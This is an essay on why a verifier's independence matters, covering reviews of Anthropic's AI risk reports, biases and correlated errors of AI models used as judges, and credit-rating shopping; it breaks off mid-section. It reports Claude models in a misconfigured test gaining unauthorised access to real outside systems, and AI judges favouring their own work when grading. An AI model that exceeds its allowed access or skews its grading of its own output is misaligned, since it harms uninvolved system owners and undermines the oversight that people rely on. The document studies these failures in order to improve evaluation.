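# Why a verifier's independence matters for trust in contested technical claims

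## Claims that outsiders cannot check for themselves

Independent verification means having an outside party examine a technical claim and report on it to people who must act on the claim but cannot examine it themselves. Investors depend on it when they buy bonds, and so do jurors when an expert tells them that a fingerprint matches. Companies and governments are now deciding who should verify claims about artificial intelligence.

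In its *System Card* (2026), a safety document published in September with two versions of its Claude model, the AI company Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend) at "low rather than very low". Anthropic had raised the risk from very low in August because of a run of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers would want an independent verifier because they cannot tell for themselves whether the new grade is correct, or whether the incidents called for a move of one grade rather than two.

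Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument for the grade into eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Anthropic supports these claims with its experience of earlier models, facts about how it trained the current ones, and its own alignment tests. To check the claims, a reader would need the training records, the models themselves, logs of how staff use them inside the company, and the expertise to interpret all of this.

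The claimant is the party that makes a technical claim and gains if others believe it, in this case Anthropic. The verifier is another party that examines the claim and reports on it. Here the verifier is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its report is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A relying party is anyone who acts on the verifier's report without being able to check the claim, such as a hospital that buys the model, an insurer, a legislator, or a member of the public who never chose to use the model. Relying parties still have to trust somebody, and trusting METR instead of Anthropic helps them only if METR is better placed to deserve that trust.

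### What makes a claim contested

Most technical claims need no verifier. If a manufacturer says its kettle boils a litre of water in three minutes, a buyer can time it. A contested technical claim is harder to judge because the evidence is private or takes expertise to read, the claimant gains from being believed, and mistakes come to light late or harm someone else. A claim counts as contested if a sensible outsider has reason to doubt it and no way to settle the doubt, even if nobody is actually disputing it.

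Claimants often have good reasons to keep evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many such details should stay confidential, so they doubt that openness alone can ever give the public well-founded trust in the most capable systems. Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled METR's question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it showed overall.

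Some errors are obvious to anyone who has the documents, which makes it easy to underrate the need for expertise. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that one of its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anyone with the survey could have caught that. METR's more serious objection was that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. For this objection, METR drew on its own earlier research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

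Claimants can gain from a favorable answer. A bond seller with a good rating pays less interest, and a drug company with a successful trial has something to sell. AI developers must decide whether their systems are too risky to release while they compete on capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. A claim can still be true when the claimant gains from it. Anthropic revised its own estimate in a direction less favorable to itself, which is some reason to believe the estimate, although the company still releases models graded "low".

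Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a mistake can go undetected for months and affect people who had no part in it. The company had run Claude models through tests of hacking skill built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems whose owners were not involved in the tests. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

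Safety claims about AI are also vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Investors can check bond ratings by counting how often bonds of a given grade default, but nobody can keep such a count for AI catastrophes, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore wants evaluators to spend less effort certifying companies' statements and more effort producing and publishing their own evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra concedes that those scientists would still generally have to trust that the evaluators were not lying.

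### Who does the checking

In first-party checking, the claimant examines its own claim. In second-party checking, the customer examines it, as when a carmaker inspects a supplier's plant before ordering parts. In third-party checking, someone who is neither the claimant nor the customer examines it. A claimant can use more than one kind of checking on the same document. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the assessment of misalignment risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a review by two people inside the company and another by METR.

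Insiders know the most about what they are testing. They hold the records, know where the weak spots are likely to be, and can quickly repeat a test. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its September system card. But insiders lack credibility with outsiders. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

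Customers have a good reason to check carefully, since they lose money on a bad purchase. But few have the staff to test an advanced AI model, and those that do would repeat each other's work, which is one of Brundage and colleagues' arguments for shared outside audits. Customers also have little reason to publish what they find or to look for harms to people outside the deal. A third party can check on behalf of many people and organizations at once, including bystanders, but assessors without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

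A third-party verifier is one that is neither the seller nor the buyer. It may still depend on the seller's fees for income, so third-party status alone does not show that it is independent.

### What independence is, and what it is not

A verifier is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the answer has power over what it examines, concludes or publishes. People easily confuse independence with other qualities they want in a verifier.

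Competence is the ability to reach the right answer. A retired judge with no connection to any AI company would be fully independent but could not read a training log, which the engineers who built the model can read very well.

A verifier with close ties to a claimant can still be honest, in the sense of reporting what it believes. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but denies its independence. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, Gyges remarks, would generally be considered conflicted. These ties are reasons to doubt METR's independence, but they do not show that any particular finding is wrong. In the review of the survey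 argument, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though it agreed with the company's conclusion because of other evidence. This shows that METR can be honest despite its ties, but it does not fully answer Gyges, who also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

A verifier is neutral if it has no preference about the answer, and it can be independent without being neutral. For example, an environmental group that has campaigned against a factory for years might pay for its own tests of the river downstream. The group is independent of the factory, but it plainly hopes to find pollution.

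A verifier is accountable if somebody can make it answer for its mistakes. A researcher who tests software under a pseudonym and posts the flaws online is independent of software companies but answers to no one, whereas an internal audit department answers to its board but works for the company it audits. Accountability can weaken independence because whoever can punish a verifier has influence over it, so it matters who holds that power. Brundage and colleagues would give it to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. Cotra looks to the scientific community, which can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one if evaluators publish their evidence and methods.

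### Fields with longer experience

Other industries have had these problems for much longer than AI developers have. A company or government that borrows money by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, to grade how likely it is to repay, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Investors rely on the grade but see little of the seller's books. Factories in some countries similarly hire the pollution auditors who report on their emissions to a regulator.

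A forensic laboratory compares traces from a crime scene, such as fingerprints, DNA or the marks on a bullet, with samples from a suspect. The prosecution claims that the traces and samples match, and the court relies on the laboratory's report. Many of these laboratories belong to police forces.

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo, because knowing could bias the results. A data monitoring committee, which is separate from the trial's sponsor, reviews the results as they accumulate and advises whether the trial should continue. Patients depend on the committee to notice harm early, and regulators depend on it to keep the sponsor from using interim results to steer the trial.

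Software companies hire outside specialists to look for flaws that an attacker could use. The contract for a security audit specifies which parts of the program the specialists will examine and for how long, and often who may read their report. The company's customers rely on the audit but seldom help negotiate the contract.

AI evaluation is the youngest of these fields. Private groups such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test what a model can do and how it behaves, and some also review a developer's own safety reports. When they see non-public information, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

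Practitioners disagree about how much AI evaluators can borrow from software security. At the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws, thought that finding vulnerabilities was very similar in AI and ordinary software. Chowdhury thought it was harder in AI because the systems behave probabilistically and testers struggle to identify how a harm comes about. Both may be right. Looking for a flaw is much the same in either field, but a developer who calls a risk low is claiming that something is absent, and a tester who finds nothing has not yet confirmed that claim.

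### Six respects of independence

A verifier may be free of the claimant's hold in one respect and firmly in its grip in another. Six questions separate the respects:

1. Selection: who chooses the verifier, and can that party drop it in favour of one whose opinion it prefers?
2. Payment: who pays the verifier, and does the money, now or in future, depend on what it reports?
3. Judgement: what shapes the verifier's judgement apart from the relevant evidence, such as knowing which answer a client or colleague expects?
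4. Control of evidence: who decides which data, systems and people the verifier may see, and could it gather evidence without the claimant's help?
5. Scope and publication: who sets the questions that the verifier examines, and who decides whether, when and in what form other people read the answers?
6. Personal ties: what friendships, shared workplaces, and past or hoped-for jobs connect the verifier's staff with the claimant's?

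A verifier's independence depends more on the particular engagement than on the organisation. For the October review of the claim that misalignment risk is low, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the assessment that METR published sixteen days later, the personal ties were presumably the same, but the evaluators had much deeper access. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

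## Why independence should change what a reader believes

The friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies have no effect on whether the risk from Anthropic's models is low. They do affect how far METR's agreement should persuade a reader. The argument runs as follows:

1. A verifier's report is evidence for a claim only so far as the report would have been less likely had the claim been false.
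2. Dependence on the claimant makes a favourable report likelier when the claim is false.
3. A favourable report from a dependent verifier therefore supports the claim less than the same report from an independent verifier of equal skill.

A broken thermometer illustrates the first premise. If the needle is stuck at 20 degrees, it is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. An inspector who signs every certificate also tells people little, even if most of the buildings are sound.

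The second premise is a generalisation about how people behave, and it has exceptions. It does not require anyone to lie, because interests can also distort opinions that an expert sincerely holds, as Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is large, but the companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they expected to do well. A better test would start with claims known to be false and count how often each verifier accepts them. Researchers can do this with AI models that check computer code, because running the code shows whether it works.

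A reader who cannot tell whether a verifier's ties to the claimant influenced its report has to allow for the possibility that they did. Doing so does not accuse the verifier of misconduct, but it means an honest verifier with such ties gets less trust than it deserves.

### The arithmetic of approval and rejection

A reader who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false would expect 100 of 200 such claims to be true. If a careful verifier passes 95 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, then 95 of the 115 claims it passes are true. Its approval should therefore raise the reader's belief in a claim from 50% to about 83%.

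Now suppose the reader thinks there is a one-half chance that the verifier passes everything. Averaging over the two possibilities, the reader should expect it to pass 97.5 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. Its approval raises belief only to 97.5 out of 157.5, or about 62%. The doubt hardly changes the number of true claims that pass, but it triples the number of false ones. Other degrees of doubt give these results:

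| Chance that the verifier passes everything | Belief after approval | Belief after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 6% |
| 10% | 77% | 6% |
| 25% | 71% | 6% |
| 50% | 62% | 6% |
| 90% | 52% | 6% |

The approval should also make the reader more suspicious of the verifier, because a rubber stamp would have passed all of these claims, while a careful verifier would have passed only 57.5% of them. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the verifier was a rubber stamp should raise that to about 63%.

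Doubt about a verifier weakens its approvals but not its rejections, as the last column shows. The careful verifier rejects 5 true claims and 80 false ones, so its rejection lowers belief to 5 out of 85, or about 6%. The reader should expect the doubtful verifier to reject 2.5 true claims and 40 false ones, which gives the same 6%. A rubber stamp never rejects anything, so a rejection shows that the verifier is careful, however unlikely the reader thought that was.

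A reader who shares Gyges's worries about METR should give nearly full weight to its criticism of Anthropic's survey evidence, because friendship with the company's staff is unlikely to have produced it, and should discount METR's agreement with the company's conclusion. The arithmetic also explains why a claimant's power to block publication matters so much. The claimant has most reason to block the reports that a suspicious reader could most safely rely on.

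The asymmetry holds only if the reader knows which way the verifier leans. When an environmental group tests the river below a factory it has campaigned against, the asymmetry is reversed, and a finding of clean water is more persuasive than a finding of pollution. A verifier may also be careless rather than biased. If there is a one-half chance that it decides by tossing a coin, its rejection lowers belief only to about 30%, because a coin toss is as likely to reject a true claim as a false one.

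### What agreement is worth

A reader who doubts one verifier might look for a second and a third. Whether this helps depends on the verifiers' independence of error, which means that one verifier's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to make the same mistake. This is different from independence of interest, which means that none of them has a stake in the answer. Three scrupulous auditors who all work from the same faulty records have independence of interest but not independence of error.

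Suppose three verifiers each approve 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If their errors are unrelated, all three approve the same false claim 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors coincide, all three approve it 20% of the time, and the second and third verifiers add nothing. For a reader who starts at even odds, three approvals raise belief in the claim to about 99% in the first case and 83% in the second.

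Goldman gives a general formula for what a second opinion adds. Let X and Y be two experts who both accept a claim. The weight of their agreement depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false, and this ratio splits into two factors:

P(X and Y accept, if true) / P(X and Y accept, if false) = [P(X accepts, if true) / P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts, given that X does, if true) / P(Y accepts, given that X does, if false)]

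The first factor is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds to it. If X is a guru and Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y adds nothing, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, because the second factor is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Occasional disagreement makes Y look independent, but Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

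Y can meet this condition in two ways. It can bypass X, as a second eyewitness or a laboratory running its own experiment does. Or it can start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. A verifier that reviews a claimant's report without repeating the tests can therefore add something, if it would have noticed bad reasoning.

Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that readers should treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field have usually learned from the same teachers or authorities. A small group of experts who reached their views separately can therefore outweigh a larger group who did not. Goldman admits that laypeople often cannot tell which group is which, and that a field-wide bias is especially hard for them to see.

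### AI models that judge AI models

Developers and researchers now use AI models to grade the output of other models, because there is too much of it for people to read. These AI judges are a good test of Goldman's argument. Researchers can ask dozens of them the same question, and many of the questions have known answers. The judges also earn no fees and have no careers to protect, so if they make the same mistakes, financial interest can't explain it.

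*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

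Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marked a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

The hope that a panel of judges will do better than a single judge rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785: if voters are each right more often than not, and vote independently, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each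 pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent votes would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

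Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of sentences that people disagreed about. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges picked the better of two responses, a task closer to what evaluators ask of them.

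The overlap between different models' errors varies a good deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters, and the correlation between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini was 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 other tasks and reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. So a reader cannot assume that models from different companies make independent errors, or that a correlation measured on one kind of question holds for another.

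Different kinds of judges can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a specialised "decision model" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident mistakes. The researchers could not tell whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters was responsible.

Judges can also agree often because one verdict is much more common than the other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that judges who label nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time, whatever their quality. Two judges that each labelled 95% of responses "safe" at random would agree on more than 90% of them. Most safety checks find nothing wrong, so raw agreement on safety verdicts is nearly useless without a correction for chance.

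### Judges that favour their own kind

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that, across 130 models, mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

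In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers. No model judged its own output, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Across 9,312 judgments, an answer still received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in its own family than from other judges. Much of this gap seems to come from familiarity. Models could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the gap by 61%.

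Newer models show the pattern too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, every model placed its own answers higher than the other models placed them. The gap ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places, with a mean of 1.22. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so nobody yet knows which rankings were best. But the models cannot all have been right, because one answer can only move up a ranking if another moves down.

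The judges in that experiment did not know who had written what. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Anthropic tested for this kind of bias by checking whether its models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. For the two least biased models, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But a test that changes only the label cannot detect a preference for Claude's style, and the medical results suggest that style, or something like it, accounts for most of the effect.

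Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the second premise in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass a set of tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times more likely to pass a failing program of its own than one by an unrelated model. The ratio was below two for both Claude models in the study and close to one for several others. GPT-5's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem because its few mistakes were concentrated in its judgments of its own programs. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced this kind of bias but did not remove it.

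Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that most findings of self-preference show favouritism, because a judge that has answered a question badly is poorly placed to grade any answer to it. They took cases where the judge had written the worse of two answers, replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model, and checked how often the judge still voted for the bad answer. On average, it did so almost as often as when the bad answer was its own. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

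Other evidence also suggests that the bias is not universal. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found that its comparisons between models held whichever judge did the grading.

Roytburg and colleagues have probably shown that "narcissism" is the wrong word for most of this. Whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated mistake matters less to someone relying on the verdict than to someone choosing a remedy. If a model passes its own faulty program because it misses the same mistake twice, its approval is as weak as if it had favoured its own work. But replacing the judge removes only the favouritism, and doesn't fix a mistake that many models make.

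### Judging evidence on its merits

A verifier's independence hardly matters for the parts of a report that a reader can check. For those parts, a critic would be right to object that an argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it, and that asking who paid for the report is a way of avoiding its contents. METR's point about the missing survey answer, for instance, was right or wrong whatever friendships its staff had.

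But contested claims contain much that the reader cannot check. Goldman separates "exoteric" statements, which a layperson can assess, from "esoteric" ones, which only experts can assess, and experts' arguments rest heavily on the esoteric kind. Laypeople also have trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and they seldom know what objections an expert has left out. A dependent verifier could write only accurate sentences and still omit the most damaging test.

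Goldman thinks laypeople can learn something from watching experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the audience cannot follow the details. But a verifier's report usually appears without an opponent to raise objections. Fluency is a poor substitute for such a debate, since people can be coached in it. A sensible reader will therefore judge the checkable parts of a report on their merits and discount the rest according to who wrote it.

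### Reputation

Another objection is that verifiers sell credibility, so those that depend on fees have the most to lose from a false approval. Suppose that passing a false claim earns a verifier $1 million, and that exposure would cost it $10 million in future business. Passing the claim then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 10%. On these figures, a reader could have reason to believe a verifier even if its client pays it and it cares only about profit.

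For this to work, mistakes must be discovered soon enough to hurt the people who made them. Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. For example, people who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted, if they are in its path. Patients can tell whether a treatment worked, and drivers can tell whether a repair did. But Goldman notes that jurors have no opportunity to look up the track records of the experts who testify.

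When disasters are rare, a verifier's track record is weak evidence of how much risk it accepts. Suppose one verifier approves only systems with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and another approves systems with a 1% chance. The chance of a typical system getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% for the first verifier and 90% for the second. A decade without a catastrophe therefore barely distinguishes them, although the second approves ten times the yearly risk.

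For reputation to keep a verifier honest, it must also be a reputation with the people who rely on its judgment. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly. Her future income depends on her reputation with those lawyers rather than with jurors, which gives her a reason to testify strongly for the defence in the current trial. Reputation is therefore a good safeguard when errors surface quickly and the people harmed by them can take their business elsewhere. Credit rating agencies have long relied on this argument, and their record is a harder test of it than any of Goldman's examples.

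### What insiders know

The last objection is that independence reduces accuracy, because the people closest to a system know the most about it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives some idea of how large the loss can be. It tested three AI judges on 1,100 claims, first without the source document for each claim and then with it. The judges' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad claims so that a coin toss scores 50%, rose from 57–59% without the document to 78–80% with it. The judges differed in ability, but without the document the best and worst were only about two points apart, so skill did little to make up for the missing evidence.

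These figures allow a rough comparison between an uninformed outsider, who is right 58% of the time, and an informed insider, who is right 79% of the time when judging honestly. The comparison assumes that each makes mistakes equally often on true and false claims, and that the reader starts from even odds. The outsider's approval then raises the reader's belief in a claim to 58%. The insider's approval raises it to 79% if the reader trusts the insider completely, and to about 60% if there is a 50% chance that the insider would approve any claim. The insider's approval remains stronger evidence than the outsider's until that chance reaches about 57%. A reader who has to choose should therefore often prefer a somewhat compromised insider to an uninformed outsider.

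But a verifier can often be both independent and well informed. In the experiment, accuracy rose because the researchers handed over a document, and a claimant can give documents to an outsider too. The objection holds for knowledge that is harder to transfer, such as the sense an engineer develops, over years of working on a system, of where it is likely to fail. Insiders' warnings are then especially valuable, since their ties to the claimant give them no reason to invent bad news. Their reassurance is weaker evidence, partly because of loyalty and partly because engineers who overlooked a flaw when they designed a test may well overlook it again when they review the results. Kim and colleagues' judges similarly accepted the wrong answers that they had given themselves.

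## Who selects and pays the verifier: credit ratings and pollution audits

Investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s, according to *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015). The three big agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, now all charge the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. The agencies say that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. Researchers can test this by comparing how an agency treats its more and less valuable clients.

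### How an agency rates a structured bond

A structured bond is a claim on a pool of other debts. One kind, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), often held pieces of other mortgage bonds. Under issuer-pays, an agency rates a CDO roughly as follows:

1. An investment bank, called the arranger, gathers a pool of debts and divides the income from them among classes of securities called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the highest only after wiping out everything below it.
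2. The arranger shows the pool to one or more agencies, hears what grades each would give, and decides which to hire.
3. The agency's analysts grade the debts in the pool. They accept their own agency's earlier grades at face value, usually mark down those of rival agencies, and judge the ungraded debts themselves.
4. The analysts estimate how likely the debts are to default together. The agency has standard values for this, but analysts can adjust them.
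5. A computer model turns these estimates into a level of losses that the pool should exceed only as often as the safest corporate bonds default. A tranche qualifies for AAA, the top grade, if it could survive losses above that level.
6. A committee approves the grades, the agency publishes them, and the issuer pays.
7. A separate surveillance team at the agency monitors the pool, and its findings can lead to an upgrade or a downgrade.

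The seller has power over the agency both when the arranger chooses whom to hire and when the issuer pays. Before the financial crisis, agencies charged nothing for a first look at a pool of mortgages, so a bank could collect several free previews and hire the agency with the best offer, as Lucas (2023) recounts in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. An agency that lost the job sometimes received a fee for its analysis, but typically it earned nothing unless it issued the rating.

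Analysts have the most room for leniency when they estimate how likely debts are to default together. Suppose a pool holds two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if both default. The tranche has a 1% chance of loss if the defaults are unrelated and a 10% chance if the loans always default together. An analyst can therefore change the estimated risk tenfold without altering the grade of either loan, and investors cannot check the estimate when the tranche goes on sale. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010), arrangers typically obtained AAA grades for 70% to 85% of a structured deal.

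### How shopping misleads when every verifier is honest

Shopping means asking several verifiers for an opinion and using only the most favourable. It misleads people even if no verifier bends its standards. The careful verifier from the earlier arithmetic passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claimant can approach three such verifiers whose errors are unrelated, all three will reject a false claim 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so at least one will approve it about 49% of the time. The claimant then publishes that approval without disclosing the rejections.

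A reader who sees one approval without knowing how many verifiers the claimant asked will trust it too much. The table shows what a reader who starts from even odds should believe.

| Verifiers asked | Chance that a false claim finds an approval | Belief warranted by one published approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

The claimant has this advantage as long as it can choose which report other people see. Changing who pays would not solve this, since the verifiers in the example could be working for free. An AI developer that commissioned three confidential evaluations and released one would have the same advantage.

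Readers could protect themselves by requiring two approvals. A false claim gets at least two out of three only about 10% of the time, and a reader who sees two should raise their belief that the claim is true to about 91%. If the verifiers all make the same mistakes, a second approval adds nothing, but shopping is useless too, because a claim rejected by one verifier would be rejected by the rest. Shopping helps claimants most where honest experts disagree, which is why economists expect more of it for complicated securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which every agency reports its honest estimate and the published ratings of complex assets are still too high.

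Published ratings probably overstate how much the agencies agreed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that when S&P and Fitch had both rated a tranche, they gave it the same initial grade 81% of the time, and that the correlations between the three agencies' grades ran from 0.96 to 0.98. But some of that correlation reflects real differences between very safe and very risky tranches, and the data omit the opinions that arrangers declined to buy. The 49% is best read as an illustration of how shopping works, not an estimate of how often bad bonds got good ratings.

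### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, and nearly a third of them had started at AAA. The cuts were also unusually deep, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. A notch is one step on the rating scale, and five notches separate AAA from A. During the wave of corporate bankruptcies in 2002, Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer from the comparison that many of the structured ratings had been too high from the start.

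Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches that CDOs had bought as investments, comparing each tranche's grade at issue with its grade in January 2008. A seller who can get the desired grade from only one agency will publish only that rating, so tranches with a single rating should have been downgraded more often. After allowing for the type of security and when it was issued, the researchers found that a tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of three points. Among tranches that began at AAA, those with one rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. The unadjusted rates showed the opposite pattern, with downgrades for 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Investors may have demanded more ratings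 for the securities that were hardest to judge.

Tranches rated by S&P alone did worst. S&P's model for rating CDOs backed by corporate debt had assumed no correlation between defaults in different industries. In 2005, analysts at the bank Wachovia said that S&P's dominant share of that market was no surprise given such a generous assumption.

However, shopping cannot explain most of the collapse. Only 6% of the tranches had a single rating, while 86% had two or three, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping was the main cause. A second rating does not rule out pressure, because a seller who can threaten to drop one of two agencies may be able to push both towards leniency. But the larger failure was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, so even an investor who insisted on three ratings got the same mistake in all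 of them. On average, 70% of the assets in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs.

### Better grades for better clients

A seller can shop among honest agencies for a favourable rating, but an agency may also skew its judgement to please a client. Counting downgrades is not enough to distinguish the two, and three pairs of researchers have tried different ways to do so.

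Efing and Hau compared how different agencies rated the same issuer's deals. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more structured business than Fitch between 1999 and 2011. If agencies favour good clients, S&P should have rated the bank's deals more generously than Fitch did. Efing and Hau examined 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency, and converted each agency's grades for a deal into the extra interest investors usually demand at those grades. They adjusted for how many of the underlying loans were behind on payments nine months later, and for the loss cushions built into each deal.

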